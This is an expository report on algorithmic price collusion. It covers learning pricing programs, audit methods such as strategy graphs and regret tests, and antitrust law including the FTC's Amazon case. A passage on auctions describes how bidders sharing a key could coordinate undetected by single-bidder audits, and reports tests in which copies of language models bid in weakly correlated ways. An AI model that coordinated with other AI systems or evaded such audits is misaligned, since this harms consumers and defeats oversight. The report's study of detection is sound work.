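Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, studied programs that treat their firm as a monopolist. The programs use a "bandit" algorithm, named after slot machines, which treats each price as a machine with an unknown average payout. For each price, the basic version calculates

average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

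where t is the current period and n is the number of times the firm has charged that price. It then charges the price with the highest total. The second term makes the program try prices it has neglected. If only one seller existed, this method would be certain to find the most profitable price.

Suppose two such programs enter the two-price market and each tries both prices once. If they choose the same price each time, both record 4 for the high price and 2 for the low one, so the high price looks better. If they choose opposite prices, both record 1 for the high price and 6 for the low one. Both then charge the low price and earn 2, which lowers that price's average until they return to the high price together and earn 4. Either way, the programs have identical records after two periods, so they make the same choice in every later period. Hansen, Misra and Pai prove that, without random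 variation in demand, the share of periods with low prices falls to zero.

The simulations used 91 prices and a market in which a firm charging p sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r units when its rival charges r. The competitive price is 0.40 and the joint monopoly price is 0.80. A firm that raises its price by 0.10 loses 0.09 units of sales if it acts alone, but only 0.03 if its rival makes the same change at the same time. A program that ignores its rival's price treats this smaller loss as the effect of its own price increase, so it underestimates how sensitive customers are to its price. The best price for a monopolist that lost sales at that rate would be 0.48 / (2 × 0.3) = 0.80, the same as the joint monopoly price.

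Random noise in profits can prevent this by making the firms' experiments diverge. The researchers ran 500 simulations, each lasting two million periods, for each level of noise. With noise of up to 0.1 either way, the median price was 0.75, and the two firms' prices were within a cent of each other in 69% of simulations. With noise of up to 1, the median price was 0.64. With noise of up to 10, it was 0.47, and the prices were within a cent in 3% of simulations. The researchers also tested a simpler program that charged a random price 1% of the time and otherwise charged the price with the highest average profit. Its median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every level of noise.

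Hansen, Misra and Pai also examined prices for 830 products on Amazon. They used variation in the number of new reviews as a rough measure of how noisy demand was. Where demand was steadiest, the two leading sellers charged more relative to other sellers, as the theory predicts. This is weak evidence, because the researchers did not know the sellers' costs or which of them used learning algorithms. The leading sellers' prices also moved together most closely where neither appeared to use software that tracked competitors. Those sellers may have been using programs that ignore rivals, or no programs at all.

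Programs that take rivals' prices into account can make a related mistake. In a model by Cho and Williams, each firm fits a straight line to how its rival's price responds to its own, then sets the price that maximises its current profit. In some episodes the two prices move closely together, and the firms reach collusive prices even though neither considers future profits.

### What happens when learners cannot see rivals' prices?

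The third step of Harrington's research programme is to bar the suspect property and rerun the learning algorithms. No experiment described here bars punishment while still allowing ordinary competitive reactions. Several go further and remove rivals' prices from the program's inputs. The programs in these experiments would also be legal under a narrower ban on punishment, so such a ban could fail to prevent any high prices they set.

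When Calvano and colleagues removed all memory, profits were close to the competitive level. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tried a weaker restriction in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, giving each Q-learning program only its own last price as input. With 20 possible prices, this reduced the number of situations each program could face from 400 to 20. They repeated the experiment for firms with different costs.

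The restricted programs reached high profits in only some of these markets, mainly those with higher costs. Most of the prices available in those markets were below the competitive price, so the set of available prices does not explain the high profits. When the frozen programs were paired with new partners, they earned almost the same profits, whereas unrestricted programs had lost their high profits. However, unrestricted programs had earned high profits in every market they trained in, so the restriction made collusion more robust to new partners but did not make it more common.

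Eschenbaum and colleagues argue that the restriction forces programs to learn simpler patterns that work with any partner. A more mechanical explanation is that a program that has stopped learning and looks only at its own last price follows a fixed sequence of prices, whoever its rival is. If it has settled on a high price, it will keep charging that price in any market it enters. A high price that persists with a new partner therefore does not show that the two programs have found a way to cooperate.

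It also means the high prices are not an equilibrium. Since neither program can respond to the other's price cut, each must be missing a profitable cut. The self-punishment that Courthoud described is a likely reason. When a program experiments with a lower price, its own table may lead it through several unprofitable prices before it returns to the high one. The cut then appears unprofitable, although holding a well-chosen lower price would have raised the program's profit.

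The table compares the experiments in which programs could not see rivals' prices.

| Experiment | What the program could use | How it learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | no past prices | random experiments that became rarer | profits slightly above competitive |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | its own last price | random experiments that became rarer | high profits in some markets |
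| Hansen, Misra and Pai, bandit | average profit from each price | fixed formula | median price from close to competitive to near-monopoly, depending on noise |
| Hansen, Misra and Pai, simpler program | average profit from each price | 1% random experiments | nearly competitive prices |

Hiding rivals' prices from algorithms is not enough to guarantee competition. The two versions by Hansen, Misra and Pai used the same information in the same market, so their results must differ because of how the programs experimented.

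A ban could raise prices in some markets. If firms train their programs privately and then freeze them, results from Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest that unrestricted programs would compete when used against each other. Programs that could respond only to their own last price would keep prices high in the higher-cost markets. The advantage of unrestricted programs would fade if they learned to collude again in the market. Eschenbaum and colleagues recommend that authorities also watch for firms coordinating how they design their algorithms. A law requiring every firm to ignore rivals' prices would itself impose some of that coordination.

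### If the programs are making mistakes, is it collusion?

Most of the learners in this section keep their prices high because they have not learned that a cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues would call this spurious collusion. In Hansen, Misra and Pai's least noisy simulations, each firm earned about 81% of what it could have earned against its rival's prices. A firm that switched to a better program would undercut its rival and take the extra profit, so competition between software vendors might solve the problem without legal intervention.

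This is less reassuring if firms judge software by its results. The manager in Harrington's opening story saw her profits rise and kept the program. In the two-price market, she would compare the 4 she now earns with the 2 she used to earn, and would have no reason to suspect that she could earn 6. If she did suspect it, she might also foresee that the other firm would improve its own program in response, leaving both with 2. Hansen, Misra and Pai suggest that firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified", that is, to knowingly use programs that ignore competition. A firm that kept a poor program for this reason would be colluding through its choice of software, but testing how the program reacts would not reveal it.

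The argument about mistakes doesn't apply to the random seller and the learner either, since neither could gain by changing its algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that economists may need to reconsider the view that high prices require either threats or a failure to optimise. Hartline replies that the outcome is uncompetitive but should have a different name.

In the market studied by Hansen, Misra and Pai, when the price rises from 0.40 to 0.75, customers pay 88% more per unit and buy 29% less, whether the cause is a threat or a statistical error. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso doubt that Q-learning programs punish at all, but they accept that consumers are still harmed.

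The distinction between punishing rivals and misjudging demand matters for what a court could order. A court can tell a firm to remove a rule that retaliates against price cuts. But if a program has only misjudged demand, the court would have to tell the firm to price better, which comes close to setting the price for it. Convicting the firm would also do little to deter others, because they would not know that their own programs were making the same mistake.

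A legislature could instead regulate how programs learn, for example by requiring them to keep experimenting at random. In the market studied by Hansen, Misra and Pai, charging a random price 1% of the time would cost a firm about 0.6% of its profit at competitive prices. The simpler program that did this priced almost competitively. But no single rate would be safe for every kind of program. Banchio and Mantegazza's programs also experiment at random, but their estimates still rise and fall together at moderate rates.

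## What could an auditor measure instead of punishment?

A test for retaliation misses any program that reaches high prices without retaliating. Researchers have proposed two other tests. Eschenbaum and Meylahn map what a pair of pricing policies would do in every situation once they stop learning, and study the overall pattern. Hartline and his co-authors measure how much current profit a seller passed up, without examining the policies themselves.

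### A map of every situation

In a simple example, two firms can each charge a low, middle or high price. The low price is the competitive one, the high price maximises joint profit, and the middle price is halfway between them. Each firm's price depends only on what both firms charged last period, so there are nine possible pairs of past prices to respond to. An auditor runs both firms' frozen policies on each pair to get the next period's prices, then draws an arrow from the old pair to the new one. The nine arrows form a strategy graph.

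Every route along the arrows ends in a loop, usually a single pair of prices that leads back to itself. A graph can also fall into separate parts, each with its own loop, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure only the part with the most situations. Three of their measures turned out to be the most useful:

- **Arrows into the loop:** the number of situations that lead directly to it, averaged over the price pairs in the loop if there are several.
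- **Bottleneck:** the largest number of situations whose route to the loop passes through any one situation outside it, counting that situation too.
- **Path length:** the average number of steps to the loop.

Suppose both firms use a three-price version of the one-period punishment rule. They charge the high price if both charged high or both charged low last period, and otherwise they charge the low price. "High, high" then repeats, and "low, low" leads to "high, high". The other seven situations all lead to "low, low", so eight of the nine routes to "high, high" start at or pass through "low, low". The table compares this rule with three others.

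| Rule used by both firms | Arrows into the loop | Bottleneck | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | 9 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Always high | 9 | 1 | 0.89 |
| One-period punishment | 2 | 8 | 1.67 |
| Grim | 8 | 1 | 0.88 |

The one-period rule stands out because the firms must go through a spell of low prices before they can return to high ones. The measures ignore the prices attached to each situation so that an auditor can work without knowing cost or demand. But this means that firms that always price high get the same scores as firms that always price low, and programs with no memory of past prices, such as those in the experiments by Hansen, Misra and Pai, would look perfectly competitive whatever they charged.

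### Why the grim rule disappears

Eschenbaum and Meylahn limited the market to three prices so they could list every equilibrium. As δ varies, there are 101 pairs of policies in which each policy is a best response to the other for long-run profit. They sorted the pairs by the price in the loop of the largest part of the graph.

| Average for each class | Competitive | Middle price | High price |
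|---|---|---|---|
| Number of equilibria | 28 | 48 | 25 |
| Profit-based collusion index | 0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Arrows into the loop | 6.75 | 4.33 | 2.48 |
| Bottleneck | 1.00 | 5.33 | 7.52 |
| Path length | 0.85 | 1.38 | 1.96 |

The classes separate well, but 27 of the 28 "competitive" equilibria contain a grim rule. Under the grim rule in the first table, "high, high" leads only to itself, and the other eight situations lead to "low, low" permanently. The graph therefore has two parts, and the larger one contains only competitive prices. Two firms that start at the high price stay there, but the auditor discards the part of the graph that contains their price pair.

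To fix this, the auditor could mark the prices the firms actually charge and measure that part of the graph. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn tried something similar, using the loop with the highest price, the correlation between the bottleneck and the collusion index fell from 0.94 to 0.02, because no route leads back to the high price after a grim punishment. The auditor would do better to start at the firms' actual prices, change one of them, and follow the graph's arrows. That would reveal the grim rule at once, but it is the same test as the forced price cut.

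The gap matters less for learned policies. In 97.7% of the trained pairs, the market had reached the loop in the largest part of the graph.

### How closely does the map track high prices?

The 1,800 trained pairs consisted of Q-learning programs, each choosing among 15 prices for a million periods. The researchers varied δ from 0.1 to 0.95 to get both competitive and collusive results, and the average profit-based index rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Across all the pairs, the correlation with the index was 0.67 for the bottleneck, −0.67 for arrows into the loop and 0.57 for path length, where 1 or −1 would mean that a measure tracked the index perfectly.

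A correlation of 0.67 means the measure accounts for about 45% of the variation in the index. That is useful for choosing which firms to investigate but too weak to convict one. Part of the correlation comes from mixing patient and impatient programs. The bottleneck had almost no relation to the index among the 500 impatient pairs (δ = 0.1), while the correlation was 0.73 among the 500 patient pairs (δ = 0.95). In the most collusive patient pairs, those with an index above 0.8, the median bottleneck was 223 out of a possible 224.

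The results also held with a different learning algorithm. In 600 pairs trained by decentralised Q-learning, which provably settles on an equilibrium under certain conditions, the correlations were 0.66, −0.41 and 0.55.

When Eschenbaum and Meylahn matched policies from different pairs, collusion broke down, but the average bottleneck was still 89 out of 224. The size of the bottleneck in these new pairs was unrelated to how collusive the prices were, so an auditor could find a large bottleneck in a market whose prices were close to competitive. Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no cutoff that would work across markets, and they describe the graph as a screen rather than a finding of collusion.

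Most of the arrows also come from situations that the programs rarely encountered. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* describes a policy as effectively untrained, and much like a table of random numbers, outside the region around its usual prices. Random tables also take longer than trained ones to return to their old prices, so an auditor who measured only path length would probably rate programs that had learned nothing as more collusive than programs that had learned to price high.

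### Two policies for every arrow

The auditor needs both firms' policies to draw even one arrow. If she has only firm I's policy in the three-price market, she knows firm I's next price, but the next situation could be any of three. She also needs copies of both policies from the same date, because the arrows would point elsewhere if either policy had changed.

A law based on the graph would therefore not be unilateral. A firm could not check its own software without access to its rival's, and its score could change because the rival bought a new program. The graph also does not show which firm is responsible for a bottleneck. In the pair of policies that den Boer and colleagues constructed, only firm II retaliates, and the graph has a bottleneck at "low, low". Without prices or firms' names attached, the graph's shape does not link that bottleneck to firm II.

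Other versions of the test also consider price levels. According to Eschenbaum and Meylahn, *Beyond price traces* (Zhou, 2026) classifies each loop by its price level and by how many situations lead to it, and studies ways of removing the high-priced loops. An anonymous technical disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), describes a similar method. It places each loop's average price on a scale between the competitive and joint-profit prices. It then combines the loops' excesses over a threshold into one risk score, weighting each loop by the share of situations that lead to it.

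Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.3. Two firms using the one-period rule would score 0.7, because all nine situations lead to the high price. Two firms that always price high would also score 0.7, so this method would find high prices that the unlabelled graph does not show. Two firms using the grim rule would score only 0.08, even if the market stayed at the high price forever, because only one of the nine situations leads to it. The auditor must also know the competitive price, which requires the estimates of cost and demand that Eschenbaum and Meylahn wanted to avoid.

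The disclosure suggests, as an optional step, retraining the programs without any information about past prices. If they still reach high prices, reactions to rivals are not the cause.

### Measuring the profit a seller passed up

An auditor can run the regret audit without seeing either firm's pricing policy. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, by Hartline, Long and Zhang, treats a seller as non-collusive if it comes close to maximising its current profit given what its rivals charge. The test uses calibrated regret, which here means the average extra profit per period the seller would have made by replacing each price it used with the best substitute for that price in hindsight.

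Hartline, Long and Zhang illustrate it with a market in which one buyer arrives per period. The buyer values each of two products at a random amount between $0 and $1 and buys the better bargain, or nothing if both prices are too high. Seller 1's cost is 10 cents and seller 2's is 20 cents. Their competitive prices are about 50 and 55 cents.

Suppose seller 2 charges everyone 66 cents. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 50 cents or less. It charges them 30 cents and matches seller 2's price for everyone else.

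| Seller 1's price for low-value buyers | Its price for other buyers | Its average profit per buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 66 cents | 17.8 cents |
| 52 cents | 52 cents | 17.7 cents |
| 30 cents | 52 cents | 19.7 cents |

The best single price, 52 cents, would have earned slightly less than seller 1 made. Seller 1 therefore has no regret by the ordinary measure, although it is declining to compete for most buyers. Its calibrated regret is 1.9 cents, because it could have kept the 30-cent price and replaced every 66-cent price with 52 cents.

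Sellers can still use what they know under the stricter measure. A hotel that charges more on busy nights has no calibrated regret if each price is the most profitable one for the nights when the hotel charges it. If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, prices approach an equilibrium of the one-period game, in which no seller can raise its current profit by replacing any price it uses.

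A reward-punishment scheme fails this test whatever form the punishment takes. In the two-price market, two firms that both price high earn 4 each, and either could have earned 6 by pricing low, so each has a regret of 2 per period. The audit takes the rival's prices as given, so a firm can't defend itself by saying that undercutting would have started a price war. In effect, the audit requires what Breyer thought no court could sensibly order, but an auditor can check compliance from the firm's records.

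The order still affects some firms that nobody would call collusive. In the earlier example, a slow firm charged 0.714 instead of 0.667 because it expected a faster rival to follow. It could have earned about 0.4% more by undercutting the price the rival then chose. A regulator would have to set the permitted regret high enough to allow for this.

### What the seller must record

For each period, the seller has to log the price it posted, the quantity it sold, and the probabilities with which its algorithm chose among the possible prices. The auditor does not need the rival's prices, because the rival's actions have already affected the seller's own sales. One seller's data is therefore enough, and a seller can pass regardless of how its rivals behave.

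The auditor can use the probabilities to estimate what a seller would have earned at other prices. Suppose seller 2 charges 65 cents, and seller 1 charges 60 cents in 95% of periods and 50 cents in the other 5%. Over 1,000 periods, seller 1 might make 22 sales at 50 cents. Dividing by 0.05 gives an estimate of 440 sales if it had charged 50 cents throughout. The same method gives about 339 sales at 60 cents. With a cost of 10 cents per unit, seller 1 would have earned about 0.6 cents more per period at the lower price.

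But an estimate based on 22 sales is very imprecise. Chance alone would typically shift the estimated profit at 50 cents by nearly 4 cents per period, far more than the difference the auditor is looking for. Reducing that error to 0.2 cents would take about 340,000 periods. The paper's formal guarantee requires even more data because it covers every possible pattern of demand. It requires about 1.8 trillion periods for 19 possible prices up to 95 cents, each tried at least 1% of the time, with a target regret of 0.6 cents and 95% confidence.

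The auditor adds a margin of error to the seller's estimated regret, so a seller with too short a log fails even if it has priced perfectly. Trying unattractive prices also costs the seller money. If seller 2 charges 55 cents and seller 1 would otherwise charge 50, trying each of the 19 prices 1% of the time lowers seller 1's profit by about 1.2 cents per period. That is twice the profit it gives up by holding its price at 60 cents against a rival at 65. A regulator who required this much experimentation could not also set a threshold low enough to detect those high prices. Less experimentation would reduce the lost profit but require a longer log.

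### The seller's cost

An auditor seldom knows a seller's true cost. In Hartline, Long and Zhang's method, the auditor chooses a plausible range of costs and uses the one that minimizes the seller's regret. The table shows why this helps a seller that charges 60 cents when its rival charges 65, if prices move in steps of 5 cents.

| Cost the auditor assumes | Profit at 60 cents | Most profitable price | Profit at that price | Regret |
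|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 16.9 | 50 cents | 17.6 | 0.6 |
| 20 cents | 13.6 | 55 cents | 13.6 | 0.06 |
| 30 cents | 10.2 | 60 cents | 10.2 | 0 |

A seller with a higher cost loses less when it loses a sale, so a high price makes more sense for it. If the range of plausible costs extends to 30 cents, a seller whose true cost is 10 cents can charge 60 cents with no apparent regret.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang) tests whether learning programs end up in this position by themselves. The researchers ran two Q-learning programs in this market for a million periods and repeated the experiment 100 times. Both programs knew their true costs. In most runs, they settled on prices of 60 and 65 cents. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 1.2 cents at its true cost of 10 cents, but about 0.3 cents if the auditor assumed a cost of 30 cents. With a threshold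 of 0.6 cents, the same records would fail the audit at the true cost and pass at the assumed one.

These programs had no memory of past prices, so neither a test for retaliation nor the unlabelled strategy graph would have flagged them. The regret audit can detect their high prices if the auditor has a good estimate of cost.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each market, and that vendors of pricing software log the cost each seller enters. A seller could still enter a false cost, but Hartline, Long and Zhang accept this because firms could already claim inflated costs before they used algorithms. Both papers also assume a constant cost, which is a more awkward limitation. A petrol station whose wholesale price changes every day would need an audit that followed those changes, because otherwise its competitive prices could look like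 mistakes.

### What the later version changes

The original audit requires a seller to try every possible price with some probability. A shop that never wants to charge $3.00 instead of $2.99 would have to change its algorithm to pass. The 2025 version drops this requirement by making the most unfavourable assumption the data allow. If the seller never tried a price, the auditor assumes it would have sold as much as at the next lower price it did try.

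This helps with small gaps, but larger ones remain a problem. In the earlier example, suppose seller 1 charges the best available price, 50 cents, and never tries 55. It sells to about 44% of buyers, and the auditor assumes it would have sold to 44% at 55 cents too. She calculates a regret of more than 2 cents, although charging 55 would have lowered its profit slightly. The seller also has to try some much higher prices, or the auditor will assume that those would have sold just as well. It could then fail an audit for collusion because it charged too little, even though collusion normally raises prices.

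Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that their method is at least as lenient as any method that reliably fails sellers with lasting regret. The method's harshness therefore comes from the decision to hold missing data against the seller. They defend this decision by arguing that the seller is responsible for showing that it is competitive.

They also strengthen the case against using ordinary regret. In the earlier example, seller 1 escaped detection because it could recognise low-value buyers. They construct a market in which neither seller has any such information, yet one can lead the other's learning algorithm to high prices while both keep their ordinary regret close to zero. At least one of the sellers would fail an audit of calibrated regret.

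The audit judges only one run of an algorithm. Suppose a program secretly flips a coin on its first day to decide whether to collude or compete. If it happens to compete, its records show no regret and it passes. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that no audit of the records alone could reliably do better, because the records don't show what the program would have done after the other result. Harrington's proposal concerns that kind of hypothetical behaviour. An examiner with a copy of the program could run it many times and discover the coin flip.

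### Coordination that one bidder's records do not reveal

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, argue that some profitable coordination escapes any test that uses only one firm's prices. They study an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, so colluding bidders want a low price.

Suppose two bidders each bid a random amount between $0 and $1, with every amount equally likely. The higher bid averages 67 cents if they choose independently, but only 50 cents if they always bid the same amount. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases, so a test that examines one bidder's record at a time and wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders will also flag only 5% of coordinated ones, however much data it has. The bidders could match their bids without exchanging messages if each calculated the same random-looking number from a shared key and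 public information about the auction.

The result depends on three conditions. First, the shared number must be fresh in each round. If it carries over, each bidder's own bids become correlated over time, and a test of one bidder can detect the pattern. Second, the coordinating bidders are sure to profit only in some circumstances. If they face an outsider who always bids the same amount, bidding alike can cost them more in lost auctions than it saves. Third, the test must be applied to one bidder at a time. In simulations, a test that compared pairs of bidders detected strong coordination every time.

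The profit comes from the auction's rule that only the highest bid counts, so the result does not carry over directly to shops posting prices. In the earlier market where a firm sells 1 − p + 0.5r units, suppose both firms' prices vary randomly around 0.667 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Making the two prices vary together instead of independently would raise each firm's profit by only about 0.3%.

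### Does the regret audit detect it?

A regret audit also uses the bidder's results, so the argument about identical bidding records does not apply to it. Xu and colleagues show that coordinating bidders have regret, because a bidder who knew the shared number could earn more by responding to it less strongly. But independent bidders in their model have regret too, because their bids vary randomly around the best response. In one simulation with a product worth up to $1, the regret of independent bidders was about 0.20 cents per round. With strong coordination, it fell to about 0.03 cents, because an accidentally high bid wastes less money if the rival bids high at the same time.

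An auditor who set the threshold high enough to pass the honest bidders would therefore also pass the coordinating ones. If she set it much lower, the honest bidders would fail first. But this holds only if the variation in honest bids is noise. If those bids varied because the bidders had useful private information, their regret could be close to zero, and coordination would stand out. Xu and colleagues checked the pattern in simulations with different numbers of bidders and amounts of noise, but they only conjecture that it holds in general.

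This kind of coordination was also tested among real language models. Twenty models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions, each with three different prompts. After removal of everything that public information could explain, the bids of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.053, and those of different models had a correlation of almost zero. This supports the idea that shared software can coordinate bids without any agreement, but the effect is weak, and it faded when the models chose their words more randomly.

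Comparing pairs of bidders is harder in a real market than in a simulation. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids by 39 firms competing to assemble blocks of transactions for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Many pairs already bid alike, and some were one operator using several names, which is lawful. To flag no more than 5% of apparently honest pairs, an auditor would have to ignore correlations below a threshold, which the researchers estimate at between 0.50 and 0.81. More data would not lower that threshold. The correlation between copies of a language model was only about 0.05, so this screen would miss it. At a correlation of 0.5, five coordinating bidders would take about 4.6% of the sellers' revenue, but nobody has shown that language models coordinate that strongly.

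Xu and colleagues recommend that regulators count how many independent decision-makers a market contains instead of trying to identify conspirators. For shops with pricing software, regulators would find out which shops use the same model or vendor. The count cannot show that any shop broke a law.

### Choosing between the tests

The table compares the forced price cut with the two alternatives.

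| | Forced price cut | Strategy graph | Regret audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | a frozen copy of one firm's policy, recent prices and an estimate of demand | both firms' frozen policies in every situation | one seller's prices, sales and choice probabilities, and a range for its cost |
| What it can miss | high prices without retaliation | grim rules and programs that ignore past prices | high prices that a higher cost would justify |
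| Whom it may wrongly catch | competitors who follow rivals closely | competitive pairs with leftover bottlenecks | sellers who price badly or have short records |
| Who must prove the case | the agency | the agency | the seller |

The difference in the last row matters most in practice. An agency drops the case if its examiner can't tell whether an algorithm's reaction is punishment or ordinary competition, whereas a seller fails the audit if the auditor can't estimate its regret precisely. A large online retailer might gather enough data to pass, but a shop with 50 sales a week never could. Hartline, Wang and Zhang accept that the audit suits only online markets with frequent sales and plenty of data. A law that required every firm to pass it would in effect ban pricing algorithms for small sellers.

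They are less concerned about sellers who fail the audit because they price badly, since good algorithms are available and a firm has no business reason to use a poor one. That is reasonable for a large retailer choosing new software, but harsh on a firm whose program has misjudged demand, because the firm has already lost profit from the mistake and may not know it made one.

An agency could use the audit to choose whom to investigate, without presuming guilt. It would request sales records in a market where it suspected high prices and estimate each seller's regret over a realistic range of costs. High regret would show that a seller was passing up profit, but wouldn't explain the reason. The agency could then obtain the seller's algorithm and test whether it retaliates when a rival's price is forced down. If the agency had both firms' policies and the number of situations was small, the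 strategy graph would also help, because it could reveal punishments that start far from current prices. A seller with high regret may still be charging too much even if its algorithm never retaliates, but the seller would not have broken a law against punishing price cuts.

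## Does any law prohibit such algorithms today, and could one?

No legislature appears to have passed or proposed a law that bans a pricing algorithm because of how it reacts to rivals' prices. Recent laws and settlements mostly concern firms that share software or data. A firm that trains its own algorithm on public prices and lets it punish rivals' price cuts probably breaks none of them unless it has a monopoly.

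### Laws about shared software

California's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, amended the state's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act. It applies to every industry and prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" either as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade or while coercing another person to adopt the price it recommends. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a common pricing algorithm is any methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price.

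An algorithm that only one firm uses does not fit that definition. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes a statement that businesses with their own proprietary tools "remain unaffected".

The outcome is less clear when two rivals buy the same repricing tool and each rival's copy punishes the other's price cuts. The tool is then a common pricing algorithm, but a plaintiff must still prove conspiracy or coercion. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) points out that the statute does not define "coerce". A plaintiff could argue that a tool coerces a rival if it starts a price war whenever the rival charges less than the recommended price. A court might instead limit the word to cases like a vendor pressing its customers to accept recommendations. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests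 that, in practice, the new law may prohibit only what the Cartwright Act already covered.

An earlier draft was broader. According to the California Assembly, it defined a common pricing algorithm as any process, including a machine-learned one, that uses "the same or substantially similar data" to set prices and performs a substantially similar function. Two Q-learning programs that different firms had trained separately on the same public prices might have met that definition. But the definition depended on how similar the programs were, regardless of how they responded to a price cut.

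The law's change to court procedure may matter more for retaliating algorithms. In federal court, a complaint alleging a conspiracy generally has to include facts that rule out independent action. A complaint under California's Cartwright Act no longer has to. A plaintiff whose complaint survives dismissal can demand evidence from the defendant, which could include the copy of the algorithm needed for dynamic testing. She would still have to prove an agreement if her claim depended on one.

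Other American measures are narrower. New York's law covers only residential property (Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, *AB 325 and SB 763*), and Connecticut's rule is also about rents. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells pricing software to landlords. According to Perkins Coie's *Recent Algorithmic Pricing Developments*, the government's claims concern the exchange of competitively sensitive information through such software. Bristows reports that RealPage settled by giving undertakings about its future conduct. A case like this would not reach a landlord whose own program reads advertised rents and undercuts anyone who lowers theirs, because that landlord exchanges no information with anyone.

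### Britain and the European Union

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines let firms independently monitor and respond to rivals' prices. A retaliating algorithm is therefore legal under Article 101 unless the firms also have an agreement or engage in a concerted practice.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has come closer to describing the property that a ban would target. Its paper *AI and collusion* (2026) warns about "predictable agent" algorithms, which may "follow price leadership and punish deviations" without any communication between firms. This warning does not create an offence. The main British prohibition, in Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998, still requires an agreement or concerted practice.

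The CMA can also act against coordination after a market investigation, without showing that the firms had a common understanding. It could presumably order a firm to change an algorithm that was keeping prices high. But it would have to study the whole market first, so a firm could not know in advance which pricing reactions the CMA would object to.

A firm might also create the missing contact with rivals by telling them how its algorithm works. Conventus Law suggests that an algorithm's predictable reactions may be a problem where businesses have a shared understanding of how it works. If a retailer privately told a competitor that its software would match any discount within a minute, an authority could treat the message as evidence of a concerted practice.

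### The case against Amazon

The closest American test of a single firm's pricing algorithm is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) lawsuit against Amazon, which 18 states and Puerto Rico have joined. The FTC alleges that Amazon programmed one algorithm never to discount first, but to match rivals' discounts instantly so that they would not profit from discounting. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) describes an example from the complaint. In 2017 Walmart began offering discounts to customers who collected their orders. Amazon's algorithm responded, creating what Amazon's internal documents called a "financial disincentive", and Walmart withdrew the discounts on hundreds of thousands of products.

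In 2024 the judge allowed the claim about this algorithm to proceed under section 2 of the Sherman Act, according to BCLP's *The FTC and State Case Against Amazon Highlights Risks and Impacts*. Section 2 prohibits monopolisation and does not require an agreement. A firm can therefore already be liable for an algorithm that deters price cuts, but only if it has monopoly power or is close to getting it. Two booksellers of equal size would probably not meet that condition.

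The FTC also challenges Project Nessie, an algorithm that predicted whether the cheapest online store would follow an Amazon price rise. When it predicted that the store would follow, Amazon raised its price, then lowered it again if the store did not. According to the complaint, in April 2018 Nessie set prices for more than eight million items, which customers bought for almost $194 million in total (Insurance Journal, 2023). The FTC estimates that Nessie earned Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit between 2016 and 2018.

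An Amazon spokesman told the website Search Engine Land that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie. The spokesman said Amazon used Nessie to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and scrapped it when it did not work as intended (*Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents*).

As the FTC describes it, Nessie leads price rises rather than responding to price cuts. A ban on retaliation might still cover it. In the two-price market, Nessie sets the low price if Amazon charged the high price last period and its rival charged the low one. Because the rule depends only on last period's prices, it responds the same way whether the rival didn't follow a price rise or has just undercut Amazon.

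The judge allowed the Nessie claim to proceed under section 5 of the FTC Act. When deciding whether a claim can proceed, judges assume the allegations are true, so no court has yet decided what either algorithm did. The ABA Journal reported that the trial will take place in 2027.

### Could the FTC use its existing power?

Section 5 prohibits "unfair methods of competition", and Harrington suggested that the FTC could use it against collusive algorithms. When he wrote, a 2015 policy statement committed the agency to "a framework similar to the rule of reason" (quoted in JD Supra's *FTC's New Section 5 Policy Statement*). The agency withdrew that statement in July 2021, saying that section 5 reaches beyond the older antitrust laws (FTC 2021), and issued a broader one in November 2022.

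The change made it easier for the FTC to bring a case like the one Harrington imagined, but a policy statement does not bind the courts. In a 1984 case about petrol additives, *du Pont v. FTC*, a federal appeals court rejected the agency's attempt to use section 5 against parallel pricing. The court held that a market with few sellers is "a condition, not a 'method'". A retaliating algorithm is easier to describe as a method, because it is a rule that a firm uses and could replace.

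Intent may be harder to prove. Sethi reads the Amazon ruling as allowing section 5 to reach one firm's pricing practice only if the firm also had an anticompetitive purpose. Executives who design a rule to stop rivals from discounting may leave documents showing that purpose, but the manager in Harrington's opening story, who did not understand her learning algorithm, would leave none. If section 5 requires intent, it would cover rules that people wrote to deter price cuts but miss many of the learned policies that most concerned Harrington.

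Relying on the FTC would also leave enforcement to one agency, because consumers and competitors cannot sue under section 5. Sethi notes that private plaintiffs were the first to bring most of the algorithmic pricing cases.

Businesses object that section 5 is too vague. Heather (2026), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues that the 2015 and 2022 statements both failed to define the FTC's power. The Chamber has an interest in a narrow law, but its complaint is reasonable here. If the FTC decided case by case which reactions were illegal, the first firms to lose would not have known the definition in advance.

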